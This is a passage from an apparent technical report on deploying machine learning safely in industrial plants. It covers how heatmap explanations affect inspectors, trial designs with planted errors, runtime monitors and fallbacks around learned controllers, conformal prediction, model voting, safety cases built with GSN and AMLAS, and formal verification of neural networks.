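Müller attributes this to heatmaps showing where the model found something but not what it found. The location is enough when the difficulty is knowing where to look, as with a tiny fault on a circuit board, but not when the inspector has to tell apart two kinds of defect that look alike. The factory result fits this explanation, but the review could not test it directly. It excluded studies of finding targets in images because they did not separate the benefit of heatmaps from the benefit of having a model at all.

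Whether a heatmap helps may also depend on the user's task. Heatmaps tended to help people judge the model most where it was wrong, but they helped people judge the image only where the model was right. The same heatmap could therefore help an engineer find the model's shortcuts and lead an inspector to repeat its mistake.

In all the studies that combined heatmaps with information about what the model had recognised, such as similar images from its data, people did better than with heatmaps alone. For a casting, a supplier could show the coloured region beside three past defects that the network treats as similar. But only six of the 68 studies used experts in the relevant field, so a plant would still need to try this with its own inspectors.

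### When quality is a matter of judgement

Many inspection decisions have no single right answer, unlike deciding whether a circuit board works. A chocolate bar with a pale patch, for example, may be good enough to sell. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll tested whether heatmaps shift people's standards in such cases. Participants looked at faulty bars, rated how bad each fault was and decided whether to discard the bar.

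Heatmaps led people to discard more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer with small, conspicuous ones, but only when they relied entirely on the heatmap and did not look at the original picture. Heatmaps did not make people stricter or more lenient overall.

The overall rejection rate could therefore stay the same while inspectors started rejecting different products. A plant would notice this only if it tracked rejections by type of fault. This possible shift is also a good reason to show the original picture before adding the heatmap.

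### Alarms, workload and time pressure

Researchers know much less about explanations in control rooms, where operators watch many systems at once and cannot give each alarm their full attention. Müller and colleagues cite research showing that people check automated advice less when they are short of time, have several tasks or find the advice hard to verify. All three conditions are common during a plant upset.

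Even a good explanation takes time to read. The detector described earlier raises 5,090 alarms to find 95 faulty readings. At half a minute per explanation, an operator would need more than 42 hours to read them all. She would probably stop long before that, and fewer false alarms would help her more than better explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of AI in clinical work, reports that frequent false alarms added to the burden of reviewing results, and that explanations had both good and bad effects.

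*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment that tried to separate some of these influences. It simulated the control room of a formaldehyde plant and divided the participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23. The groups differed in whether they had on-screen procedures, support from an AI system, and alarm rationalisation, which means reviewing a plant's alarms and keeping only those that require a response. The design is sensible because a plant might get much of the benefit of an AI assistant just by rationalising its alarms. But the experiment tests whether AI support helps operators, not whether explaining the AI's advice helps them.

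*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a proposed language-model assistant for the control room of a particle detector at CERN, where staff work around the clock and have to combine information from logbooks, records and manuals under time pressure. The assistant would guide them through a diagnosis step by step and link its advice to the documents. The proposal includes measuring accuracy, response time, workload and trust. Those measurements could all look good even if operators accepted every wrong diagnosis, so the trial would also need to count how often operators reject wrong diagnoses.

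The 2026 experiments with language models in simulated chemical plants do not fill this gap because they tested what the models did, not how operators responded to them.

### Losing the skill to disagree

An inspector can overrule a model only if she can still recognise a defect herself. If she spends a year looking mainly at the areas a model highlights in colour, she may become worse at searching a whole casting. Plants would then lose some of the protection they expect from human review, and would notice the loss only when the model failed.

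The experiments described here were too short to show whether this happens. The Siemens workers had 35 minutes and the chocolate experiments took about an hour. There is some evidence that heatmaps can build skill when used for training. Müller found two studies in which learners who saw heatmaps as feedback, while learning to tell similar categories apart, later did better in a test. Inspectors get practice and feedback if they decide before seeing the heatmap, but may get neither if they see it first.

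### A trial with the plant's own staff

Results vary so much between tasks that a plant has to test how its own people respond. A foundry that wants to add heatmaps to its inspection system could assign inspectors at random to three groups: one with no AI, one with the model's score, and one with the score and a heatmap. Comparing the first group with the others shows whether the model helps at all, and comparing the other two shows what the heatmap adds. All three groups should judge the same castings, at the normal pace and with the usual interruptions. Someone has to establish the right answers independently, for instance by cutting the castings open.

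A good model will make few mistakes during a short trial, so the foundry has to plant some. They should include failures of the explanation as well as of the score:

| Planted case | What the inspector sees | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A sound casting with a low quality score and a harmless scratch highlighted | Approve |
| Missed defect | A cracked casting with a high score and nothing highlighted | Reject |
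| Misplaced highlight | A cracked casting with a low score and clean metal highlighted | Reject |

The third case caused the most trouble in the chocolate experiments, and it is easy to forget because the score is right.

Five planted mistakes, as in the Siemens experiment, are too few to test whether heatmaps help inspectors reject wrong predictions. Suppose inspectors accept 14 percent of wrong predictions without heatmaps and 3 percent with them, roughly as the Siemens workers did. The foundry would need about 105 independent judgements per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Twenty inspectors judging the same five castings would make 100 judgements, but these would not be independent, because if one crack is easy to see, all twenty will probably find it. Planting 30 or 40 different mistakes is better, even if fewer inspectors take part.

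Planted mistakes should also be rare. If a third of the castings in a trial carry a wrong score, inspectors will soon become suspicious of everything. The foundry can spread the cases over several weeks and tell staff that some will appear, but not when. It should use recorded pictures or castings it has set aside, so no planted mistake can send a cracked part to a customer. A control room should use a simulator, because nobody should feed false advice to people running a live plant.

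The main results are how often each group follows correct predictions and overrules wrong ones, reported separately for each type of mistake. The foundry should also record the time per casting, how often inspectors open the original picture, and which types of fault they reject. A questionnaire about trust and workload can help explain the results. For instance, if inspectors report more trust in the model after getting heatmaps but overrule fewer of its mistakes, the heatmaps may be making them overconfident in it.

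If the trial turns out like the radiologists' experiment, inspectors will follow more right predictions but catch fewer wrong ones. Whether to keep the heatmaps then depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. The foundry may gladly accept the trade-off if a missed crack only means that a later test rejects the part, but it probably shouldn't if the casting goes into a brake.

The foundry should repeat the test without AI about every six months, using new castings of similar difficulty. If the inspectors found 85 percent of defects on their own before the foundry introduced the AI and find only 70 percent a year later, they have probably lost some of the skill they need to correct the AI. Regular shifts without the heatmap might restore that skill, and the next test would show whether they had.

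## Limiting what depends on the model

Inspectors and operators catch only some of a model's mistakes, and they may catch fewer after a year of relying on it. Engineers can also design a plant so that a missed mistake does little harm. They did this long before machine learning. A boiler, for example, has a relief valve however good its controller is. In *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024), a report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, DNV expects safety to keep depending on such barriers, which act when other systems, including AI, fail.

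### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen distinguish between making an AI safe, which requires engineers to show that the model itself will not cause harm, and using an AI safely, which requires them to show that the plant stays safe whatever the model does.

Testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for the most critical functions, so engineers also need some control over the model. They can use only techniques they know how to assure, but this makes most machine learning difficult to use. They can impose rules on what the model learns, though they may not think of every rule it needs. They can also check each output while the model runs. All three approaches limit what the model can do, so Winther and Fredriksen would rather leave the model unrestricted and rely on simpler parts around it to demonstrate safety.

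In their example of a car, adaptive cruise control can use AI because a separate function prevents collisions. They suggest that collision avoidance could use radar and simple rules, and that lane keeping could follow a cable buried in the road. The cable weakens the argument because few carmakers can count on one. An industrial plant suits this approach better because its owner controls the surroundings and often already has a conventional trip.

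### Adding a model where a trip already exists

In the first of their two designs, the plant has an ordinary controller and an independent safety function. For a compressor, the controller might set the speed while a separate trip, with its own pressure sensor, shuts the machine down if the pressure becomes dangerous. Engineers keep both and add a model and a run-time monitor. The control loop then repeats these steps:

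1. The sensors report the state of the compressor.
2. The monitor compares that state with limits set well inside those of the trip.
3. Within the limits, the model controls the compressor in the next cycle. Outside them, the old controller does.
4. If the pressure still reaches the dangerous level, the trip shuts the compressor down.

The model can keep learning in service because neither the monitor nor the trip relies on how the model works. But engineers have to build the monitor and show that no fault in the new parts can disable the trip. For example, a model that shared a processor with the trip might delay it.

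ENEOS Materials has for years used a learned controller with conventional protection at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The controller runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, because conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes how engineers trained a model on a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The model then took over the valves, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks, which stop equipment in unsafe conditions, stayed active, and operators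 could switch the model off.

In early 2022 the system ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. Yokogawa (2023), the supplier, announced that the plant had formally adopted the system and reported that the same model kept working after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. The system used about 40 percent less steam than manual control. By 2026, according to Control Global, it had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

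These are the companies' own figures, and the supplier supported the article. Even if the figures are accurate, four trouble-free years can't rule out an underlying rate of one problem every 16 months, by the calculation used earlier for trips. That rate would be far too high for a safety function, but it may be acceptable for a controller whose failures the interlocks can contain.

The same supplier's AI agents control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial savings of 10 to 15 percent in steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5 percent in power. The agents work through the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. The detailed evaluation was still under way when the article was published.

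### More work for the trip

Winther and Fredriksen write that with an independent safety function, "safety will be as before". They also accept that the change may affect safety, but say engineers need only show that the model and monitor do not interfere with the safety function. That is not quite enough, because an unchanged trip lets more accidents through if it has to act more often, as with the poor controller described earlier.

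A white paper from NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, gives the simplified formula for a plant with one layer of protection:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the trip fails on demand

Suppose the old controller lets the pressure become dangerous once in ten years, and the trip fails once in 1,000 demands. The accident rate is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years. If the model's odd behaviour raises the demands to one a year, the accident rate becomes 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 a year, ten times as high. A plant that tolerates at most 0.0005 accidents a year would no longer meet its target.

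Winther and Fredriksen answer that the monitor should limit demands by returning control to the old controller before the trip has to act. How well this works depends on the monitor. In the example, the model adds 0.9 demands a year. If the monitor and the old controller prevent 90 percent of those, 0.09 remain, and the total is 0.19, nearly twice the old rate of 0.1. To keep the increase below 10 percent, they would have to prevent about 99 percent. A plant that claims unchanged safety therefore needs evidence about the monitor too, or a trip with spare margin.

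The tenfold figure may be too pessimistic for some trips. In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) analysed a two-channel trip and found that the standard formulas increasingly overstate the danger as demands become more frequent. But the figure could also be too optimistic, because a model might make the pressure rise faster than the old controller ever did, leaving the valve too little time to act. The one in 1,000 would then no longer apply.

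The plant can at least count the demands. At the old rate, two or more demands would occur in the same year only about once in 200 years, so two in the model's first year would be good reason to switch it off and investigate.

### When the control logic also protects the plant

Some equipment has no separate trip, and the ordinary control logic keeps it safe. Winther and Fredriksen's second design adds a model to equipment of this kind. The monitor and the old logic then have to provide all the protection, and engineers must show that:

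1. the monitor detects when the equipment has left its set bounds, and transfers control before the state becomes unsafe;
2. the old logic can avoid an unsafe state from that point;
3. neither the model nor the monitor can make the old logic fail.

The old logic's good record is not enough to support the second claim, because that record comes from situations the old logic had mostly created itself. When it takes over from a model, the tank might be nearly full and the inlet pump running at full speed. The third claim covers physical damage as well as software. If the model opens and closes a valve hundreds of times a day, the valve may be worn out by the time the fallback needs it.

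Timing often decides whether the first two claims can hold. For a heated tank, a cautious limit for the monitor is:

switching temperature = dangerous temperature − fastest rise × (time to detect + time for the fallback to work)

Suppose the tank becomes dangerous at 95 degrees and can heat up by 2 degrees a minute. The monitor needs half a minute to react, and the old logic needs four minutes to stop the rise. The monitor must therefore switch to the old logic at 95 − 2 × 4.5 = 86 degrees, so the model can control the tank if it normally runs at 80. If the tank could heat up by 5 degrees a minute, the monitor would have to switch at 72.5 degrees, and the model would never control it. Winther and Fredriksen also say that whether the design is viable depends on how fast the process can change.

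Mathematical proof can support part of the case. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for people working beside robots, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The monitor takes a description of the situation, assesses the risk and selects an action. The proof does not cover how real sensors produce that description, so if a dirty sensor reports that a person within reach is two metres away, the monitor will select the correct action for someone at two metres.

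### Watching the plant or checking the command

Both designs monitor the state of the plant, but a monitor can instead check the model's output before it reaches the equipment. Monitoring the plant restricts the model least, because the monitor intervenes only at the last possible moment. Checking the output stops a bad command before it has any effect, which suits faster processes, but engineers have to specify which commands are acceptable. The monitor will then reject any command outside those rules, even one better than any the old controller would issue.

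A state monitor may protect very little, as in a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that decided every three minutes how to run the network's two combined heat and power units, boiler and heat store. If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank left its permitted range, which was 45 to 85 degrees during production, the old rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back within the range.

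| | Rules, simulation | Learned, simulation | Rules, real plant | Learned, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, degrees | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The learned controller performed better than the rules on all three measures in simulation but worse on all three in the real plant. It ran stably, but the target temperature during production was 70 degrees, so the supply could be several degrees too cool without coming near the limit that triggered the fallback. The test lasted only three days and the tanks started at different temperatures, so the size of the difference in performance is uncertain. Still, operators who care about the heat supply would want a second limit, perhaps one that switches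 back to the rules if the average shortfall over a day exceeds two degrees.

The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry. The Darmstadt simulation had matched the plant's measured gas use to within 5 percent and its electricity use to within 6 percent, so the wrong controller can still perform best in a reasonably accurate simulation.

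Output checks work best when an answer is easier to verify than to find. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, applied this idea to measuring how far the track ahead of a train is clear. A neural network finds the track in one camera's picture and proposes a path. A separate safety controller, built without machine learning, uses a second camera to check that rails run along both sides of the path, that the rails are 1,435 millimetres apart, and that the curves and slopes are possible. It then calculates the clear distance, or reports zero if it cannot confirm that the track is clear.

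The network was only about 90 percent accurate after training on 650 pictures from a train simulation game. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) explains that safety relies solely on the controller, so the network's errors need not make the train unsafe. But if one answer in ten were wrong and the controller rejected every wrong answer, the train would keep stopping unnecessarily.

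The safety argument also assumes that only a free track can look like two parallel lines the right distance apart. A neighbouring track looks the same, and Henon acknowledges that multiple tracks need further treatment. A rock between the rails might leave both visible. The system was a proof of concept, so a product would need to solve both problems, probably by adding other sensors to the cameras.

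### Unfamiliar inputs and models that decline to answer

A monitor can also act before the model makes an error, by checking whether the input resembles the training data. Suppose a compressor's motor current normally rises with its speed. A reading with high speed and low current may be within the usual range for each, even though the two never occurred together in training. The monitor can measure the distance from the new reading to the nearest stored training readings and switch to the fallback if the distance is too large.

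Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of error, though. A casting model may judge a new alloy correctly but miss a crack that looks like an ordinary shadow. The limit that triggers the fallback is also hard to set. If 1 percent of normal readings exceed it and a reading arrives every minute, the plant will switch unnecessarily about 14 times a day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses camera-guided aircraft landing as its test case, notes that monitoring methods come from separate research communities and that each covers only part of the risk.

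Setting a model to give no answer when its confidence is low prevents only some of its mistakes. If a model makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 castings, and 15 of them are among the 100 castings with the lowest confidence, sending those 100 to an inspector leaves five high-confidence mistakes in the other 900. The error rate on those 900 is about 0.6 percent, compared with 2 percent for all 1,000.

A model can be wrong with very high confidence. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested three networks that mark the track ahead of a train. In a picture from a dark tunnel, one network found no track and gave its answer the maximum confidence of 1.0, so no confidence threshold would have rejected its answer.

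### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a margin of error from a model's past mistakes, so it does not depend on the model's confidence being right. Suppose a model forecasts a bearing's temperature an hour ahead. Engineers set aside 99 past cases that played no part in training, calculate the model's error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. With n cases, a 90 percent guarantee uses the error at this position:

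position = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up

With 99 old cases, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 4 degrees, a forecast of 80 becomes a range of 76 to 84. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the errors, so there is at least a 90 percent chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error. This works for any black-box model. If the model chooses between categories, the result is a set of answers, as with the railway signals earlier.

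This assumption, called exchangeability, is that the order in which the old and new cases arrived makes no difference. Drift breaks it, and a learned controller can also break it by running the plant in states the old controller avoided.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90 percent is an average across all cases. If nine cases in ten come from steady running and the rest from start-ups, the range could contain the true temperature in 98 percent of the steady cases but only 18 percent of the start-ups, and still average 90 percent. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for start-ups, but they need at least nine past start-ups for a 90 percent guarantee and 99 for a 99 percent one.

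The guarantee also applies to the set of answers, not to the decisions based on it. Suppose a train proceeds only when the set contains a single answer. Out of 1,000 signals, 800 get a single answer and 200 get two. A 90 percent guarantee allows about 100 sets to omit the correct answer, and if all of those are single-answer sets, the train acts on a wrong answer about one in eight of the times it proceeds. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) makes a related point about learned controllers. Plant operators need to know how likely they are to approve a controller they should have refused, and standard conformal guarantees do not provide that probability. The paper proposes a method for limiting this risk, with conventional control as the fallback. It attributes the rarity of learned controllers in process plants to the lack of such certification.

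### Several models at once

Voting among models, like voting among separately written programs, is less reliable when they fail on the same cases. If three models are each wrong in 1 percent of cases and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in about 0.03 percent of cases. But if a tenth of each model's errors come from cases that all three get wrong, those cases alone make the vote wrong 0.1 percent of the time. Adding more models that fail on the same cases can't reduce the error rate below that.

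The railway study combined three networks by voting, accepting for each pixel the answer that at least two of them gave. The result was better than the best single network on 32 percent of the 2,328 test pictures, and worse than the worst one on only 13, always by a tiny margin.

Disagreement was probably more useful than the vote itself. The system multiplied its confidence by the average overlap between the networks' answers:

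adjusted confidence = confidence × (overlap of A and B + overlap of A and C + overlap of B and C) / 3

An overlap of 1 means two networks marked exactly the same pixels. In the tunnel, the network that found no track had zero overlap with the other two, so the adjusted confidence could be at most one third. That is below 0.56, the limit under which the train should slow down or stop. The researchers set that limit where their curves for accuracy and availability crossed. This method doesn't account for how dangerous a mistake would be, so a railway would have to set the limit based on the hazard.

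Agreement between the networks is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the three had different designs but were trained on the same data and given the same picture. If all three followed the wrong branch at a junction, their overlap would be close to 1 and the system would report high confidence. Most of the test pictures also showed simple scenes. The paper recommends adding different training data and different sensors. Sensors are likely to help more, since a radar may still work when fog or a dirty lens causes every network that uses the camera to fail.

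*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts on the physical world, warns that one sensing or timing failure can defeat both the check on a command and the fallback, so engineers should test the safeguards together as well as separately. For example, if the compressor's monitor and its old controller read the same pressure sensor, and the sensor sticks at a normal value, the monitor will not trigger a switch to the old controller. Switching would not help anyway, because the old controller would use the same wrong reading.

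### When the fallback is missing or too slow

A monitor that rejects a command must replace it with a fallback. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) notes that users typically supply the fallback case by case, though software can sometimes derive one from a mathematical model of the system. Stopping is the usual choice, but it is not always safe. Stopping a pump that cools a reactor producing its own heat may cause an accident. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot carrying a mug when its planned path is no longer allowed. The robot could set the mug down only if a suitable surface were within reach.

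Sometimes the fallback is a person. At Yokkaichi, switching off the model would presumably return control of the valves to the operators, some of whom may never have adjusted them by hand. Running the column manually for one shift a month would give them regular practice.

If no fallback is fast enough, engineers can limit what the model can do. They might let it change the compressor's speed by no more than 1 percent a minute, which gives the old controller time to recover, or have it recommend settings for an operator to enter. Both options reduce the model's benefit. If neither is acceptable, the plant has to show that the model itself is safe or keep its old controller.

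## Building a safety case for a learned component

A plant has to show that whatever it relies on, whether the model itself or the safeguards around it, is good enough for the job. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and aerospace do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A supplier cannot write a complete safety case for a plant it has never seen, because the argument depends on the setting.

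### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the trip shuts the compressor down when the pressure becomes dangerous". Evidence is a trustworthy record, such as a test log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

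People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a log shows that the trip's software sent the shutdown signal in all 300 tests. The log supports the claim only if the valve closes when the signal arrives, and the engineers may have disconnected the valve to keep the plant running during the tests. In that case, the claim could be false even though the log is accurate. A written argument gives a reviewer a chance to question the assumption that the valve closes.

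Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims, which GSN calls goals, go in rectangles. A slanted box holds the strategy for splitting a goal into smaller ones, a circle points to evidence, and a diamond marks a part that still needs work. Written as an outline, the trip's argument would be:

- **Goal:** The trip shuts the compressor down when the pressure becomes dangerous.
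  - **Strategy:** Consider each part of the trip separately.
    - **Goal:** The sensor reads the pressure correctly. **Evidence:** calibration records.
    - **Goal:** The software sends the shutdown signal. **Evidence:** the log of 300 tests.
    - **Goal:** The valve closes when it receives the signal. **Unfinished.**

### The six stages of AMLAS

Engineers normally trace each piece of critical software to a requirement and confirm that their tests have run all of the code. Neither check works for a neural network. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, explains that a network's individual weights do not represent design choices that anyone could trace to a requirement. Full test coverage is too easy to reach, and it cannot reveal missing training data.

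The University of York's alternative is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside the model's development. At the end of each stage, the engineers fit their evidence into a ready-made GSN argument.

| Stage | Main evidence | For the compressor model |
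|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A description of the plant and the model's role, and the safety requirements the model has to meet | The model may delay a bearing inspection but cannot affect the trip |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements, and a check that they match what the plant needs | A limit on the share of bearing faults the model may miss |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, separate data for training, developers' tests and verification, and a check of all three | Recordings that include start-ups, full load and known types of fault |
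| 4. Model learning | The model, the reasons for its design and the developers' test results | Why the developers chose a network over a decision tree |
| 5. Verification | Results from tests or mathematical proof, using data the developers did not have | Results on faults that were absent from training |
| 6. Deployment | Results from the model running in the whole system | A warning on the planner's screen when a sensor fails |

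*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence across the process. The AMLAS stages also repeat, so if verification shows that the model fails at low load, the engineers may have to collect more data or change the requirements.

The second stage is easy to get wrong because engineers must turn a practical need into numbers. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car must correctly locate pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The corresponding requirement for the model is that every box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit. This requirement doesn't cover pedestrians the model misses entirely, so the engineers need another one for them.

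AMLAS starts from the plant's safety requirements and records the assumption that they are correct. If the plant's hazard analysis omitted lubrication failure, the engineers could complete all six stages and still miss it. The method is also mainly for models trained once on labelled examples, so it suits the compressor score better than a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

### Where explanations fit in the argument

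*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* works through a GSN argument for a neural network that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The top goal is that the network meets its safety requirement of timely prediction. The argument then follows the stages of development and uses explanations as evidence in three places.

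During training, the developers used a method that estimates how much each past patient's data influenced a given prediction. They applied it to a case where the model wrongly predicted that a patient was ready to have their breathing tube removed. Of the 15 past patients whose data contributed most to the error, three had needed the tube put back within 48 hours. The developers left such patients out of the final model's training data.

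A second explanation ranked the network's inputs by their average contribution. Sedation, oxygen supply and ventilator settings came near the top, while age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. Clinicians compared the ranking with published criteria for taking patients off a ventilator, and the two matched well.

The third used counterfactuals to test robustness. For one patient, software found three sets of changes that would reverse the prediction, each involving at least five of the 25 inputs. The paper marks this part of the argument as unfinished because one patient is not enough. Even for that patient, the software may have missed a smaller set of changes that would reverse the prediction.

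The rest of the argument needs evidence other than explanations. The paper leaves the goals for data quality and correct software unfinished. The evidence for performance is a test in which the network scored 0.923 and the best interpretable model 0.827, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Hospitals would often need clinical trials as well. Clinicians also have to judge whether the reasons an explanation gives are medically sound. For the compressor, a SHAP ranking could support the claim that the score depends on signs of bearing wear, but not a claim about how many faults the model misses.

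The European project SAFEXPLAIN aims to build explainability into the design of safety-related systems from the start. According to Adra's webinar announcement, *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements*, developers lack a systematic way to do this. The announcement describes the project's approach but gives no test results, so it does not help a buyer judge whether the approach strengthens a safety case.

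### Proving a property for every input in a range

Failing to find a small input change that reverses a prediction does not prove that none exists. *NN Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024) makes the same point about deliberate attacks on a network, which can produce counterexamples but no guarantee. Formal verification can give a guarantee because it proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a range.

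A very small network shows how. Vibration is between 0.4 and 0.5 and temperature between 0.6 and 0.7, on scales from 0 to 1. The network has two units:

unit 1 = 2 × vibration − temperature, or zero if that is negative

unit 2 = temperature − vibration, or zero if that is negative

score = unit 1 + unit 2

An engineer wants to prove that the score never exceeds 0.6. Unit 1 is between 0.1 and 0.4, and unit 2 is between 0.1 and 0.3, which proves only that the score can't exceed 0.7. This limit is too cautious because it combines the lowest temperature in unit 1 with the highest in unit 2, which can't both occur at once. If she cuts each range in half and repeats the calculation for the four combinations, the highest limit is 0.6, which proves the claim for all of the infinitely many possible readings.

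Real tools calculate tighter limits and choose automatically where to cut. If they find an input that breaks the property, they report it as a counterexample. They can also run out of time before reaching an answer.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, studied these methods in a project with Collins Aerospace and reported the results in 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. Kirov and Rollini (2024) published the problem in *Benchmark* so that other researchers could test their tools on it.

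Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe three kinds of property for three versions of the network:

| Property | Question for the tool |
|---|---|
| Robustness | If 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40 percent, does the estimated life stay close to its original value? |
| Monotonicity | If readings shift in one direction by 5 to 20 percent, does the estimate respond as it should? |
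| If-then | If the inputs are within given ranges, is the estimate within the expected range? |

The competition included 62 such questions. Seven tools answered all of them, proving the property in 45 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 17. A counterexample gives the engineer exact readings to examine, though it isn't always a serious fault, since some questions allow large changes that a real bearing might never produce.

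Counterexamples can be the most useful result. Cofer describes a similar check on a network that steers an aircraft away from others. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but not always from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, a behavior nobody had intended.

The bearing proofs in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) cover only the areas around recordings in the test data. The researchers wanted to prove stability and monotonicity for all possible inputs, but narrowed the check to make the calculation practical. They left the question of how much this misses to future work. If the test data contain no recordings from a particular phase of flight, the proofs may not cover that phase at all.

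Satisfying the properties also does little to show that a network is accurate. A network that always predicted 500 hours of remaining life would be perfectly robust but useless. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière presents later work at Collins on mathematically bounding a network's error on unseen inputs, which would address accuracy more directly.

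Model size is another obstacle, and EASA says the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. In the 2026 competition, the best tool settled only 38 of 60 questions about a set of image networks that the organisers had chosen partly for their difficulty. Eight of the 13 competing tools also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the overall winner did so once. In the long term, the organisers want each tool to produce a proof that other software can check. Until then, it is sensible to run two unrelated tools.

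For the compressor, an engineer might try to prove that the risk score is never below 0.2 when vibration is above 9 millimetres per second. This is probably feasible for a network with sixteen inputs. But if the score only decides whether an inspection can wait, she could instead add a rule that no inspection waits when vibration is above that level. The rule gives the same protection and needs no proof about the network.

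### Evidence from the plant

An operator can gather much of the other evidence without special mathematics. The first step is to keep the test data separate from the training data. Suppose software cuts recordings from 20 compressors into one-minute pieces and shuffles them. Recordings of the same fault will end up in both sets, and the model can score well by recognising a fault it has already seen. All recordings of a given fault should therefore go into the same set. To learn how the model will perform on a new compressor, the operator should test it on machines left out of training altogether. A foundry should do the same with production batches, as the wafer audit did.

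Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how the system responds. An engineer can freeze a vibration reading at a normal value, swap two sensors or delay the data by an hour. She should do this on recordings or a test system, never on equipment that protects people. If a low score delays maintenance, the frozen reading is the most dangerous of the three, because a dead sensor makes a worn bearing look healthy.

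Next, the operator can run the model alongside existing practice. The model produces scores, but planners do not see them and crews keep to their usual schedule, so each inspection gives an independent check of the score.

ReMAP, a European project on aircraft maintenance, planned a similar trial. Its *D8.1 IVV strategy definition* (2021) sets out a study of current practice, followed by a six-month demonstration in airline operations. Simulations would then estimate the benefits for future fleets. The initial study provides a baseline, without which nobody can tell whether the new method is an improvement. CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, reports that the demonstration was successful and included eight tools for predicting equipment condition. It describes the demonstration as a test of how the tools worked together on one computer platform, which is useful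 but doesn't show how many failures the tools would miss.

If the trial goes well, the operator can release the model in stages, as in the bootstrapping approach described earlier. The operator should set the conditions for each stage in advance. Otherwise a manager pleased with the savings may extend the model's use after a few months without a fault, which is weak evidence when faults are rare.

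### A safety case for postponing maintenance

So far the compressor score has mostly led to extra inspections. Using it to postpone inspections is riskier, because a missed fault then stays in the machine longer than it would have without the model. In aviation, this kind of permission is called maintenance credit and is given sparingly. The German Aerospace Center's *Regulatory Aspects For Health Management In Aviation* says that companies use health monitoring in addition to their maintenance programmes, and that regulators do not yet recognise certified credit for it. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a route to credit, but only for tasks that do not affect safety.

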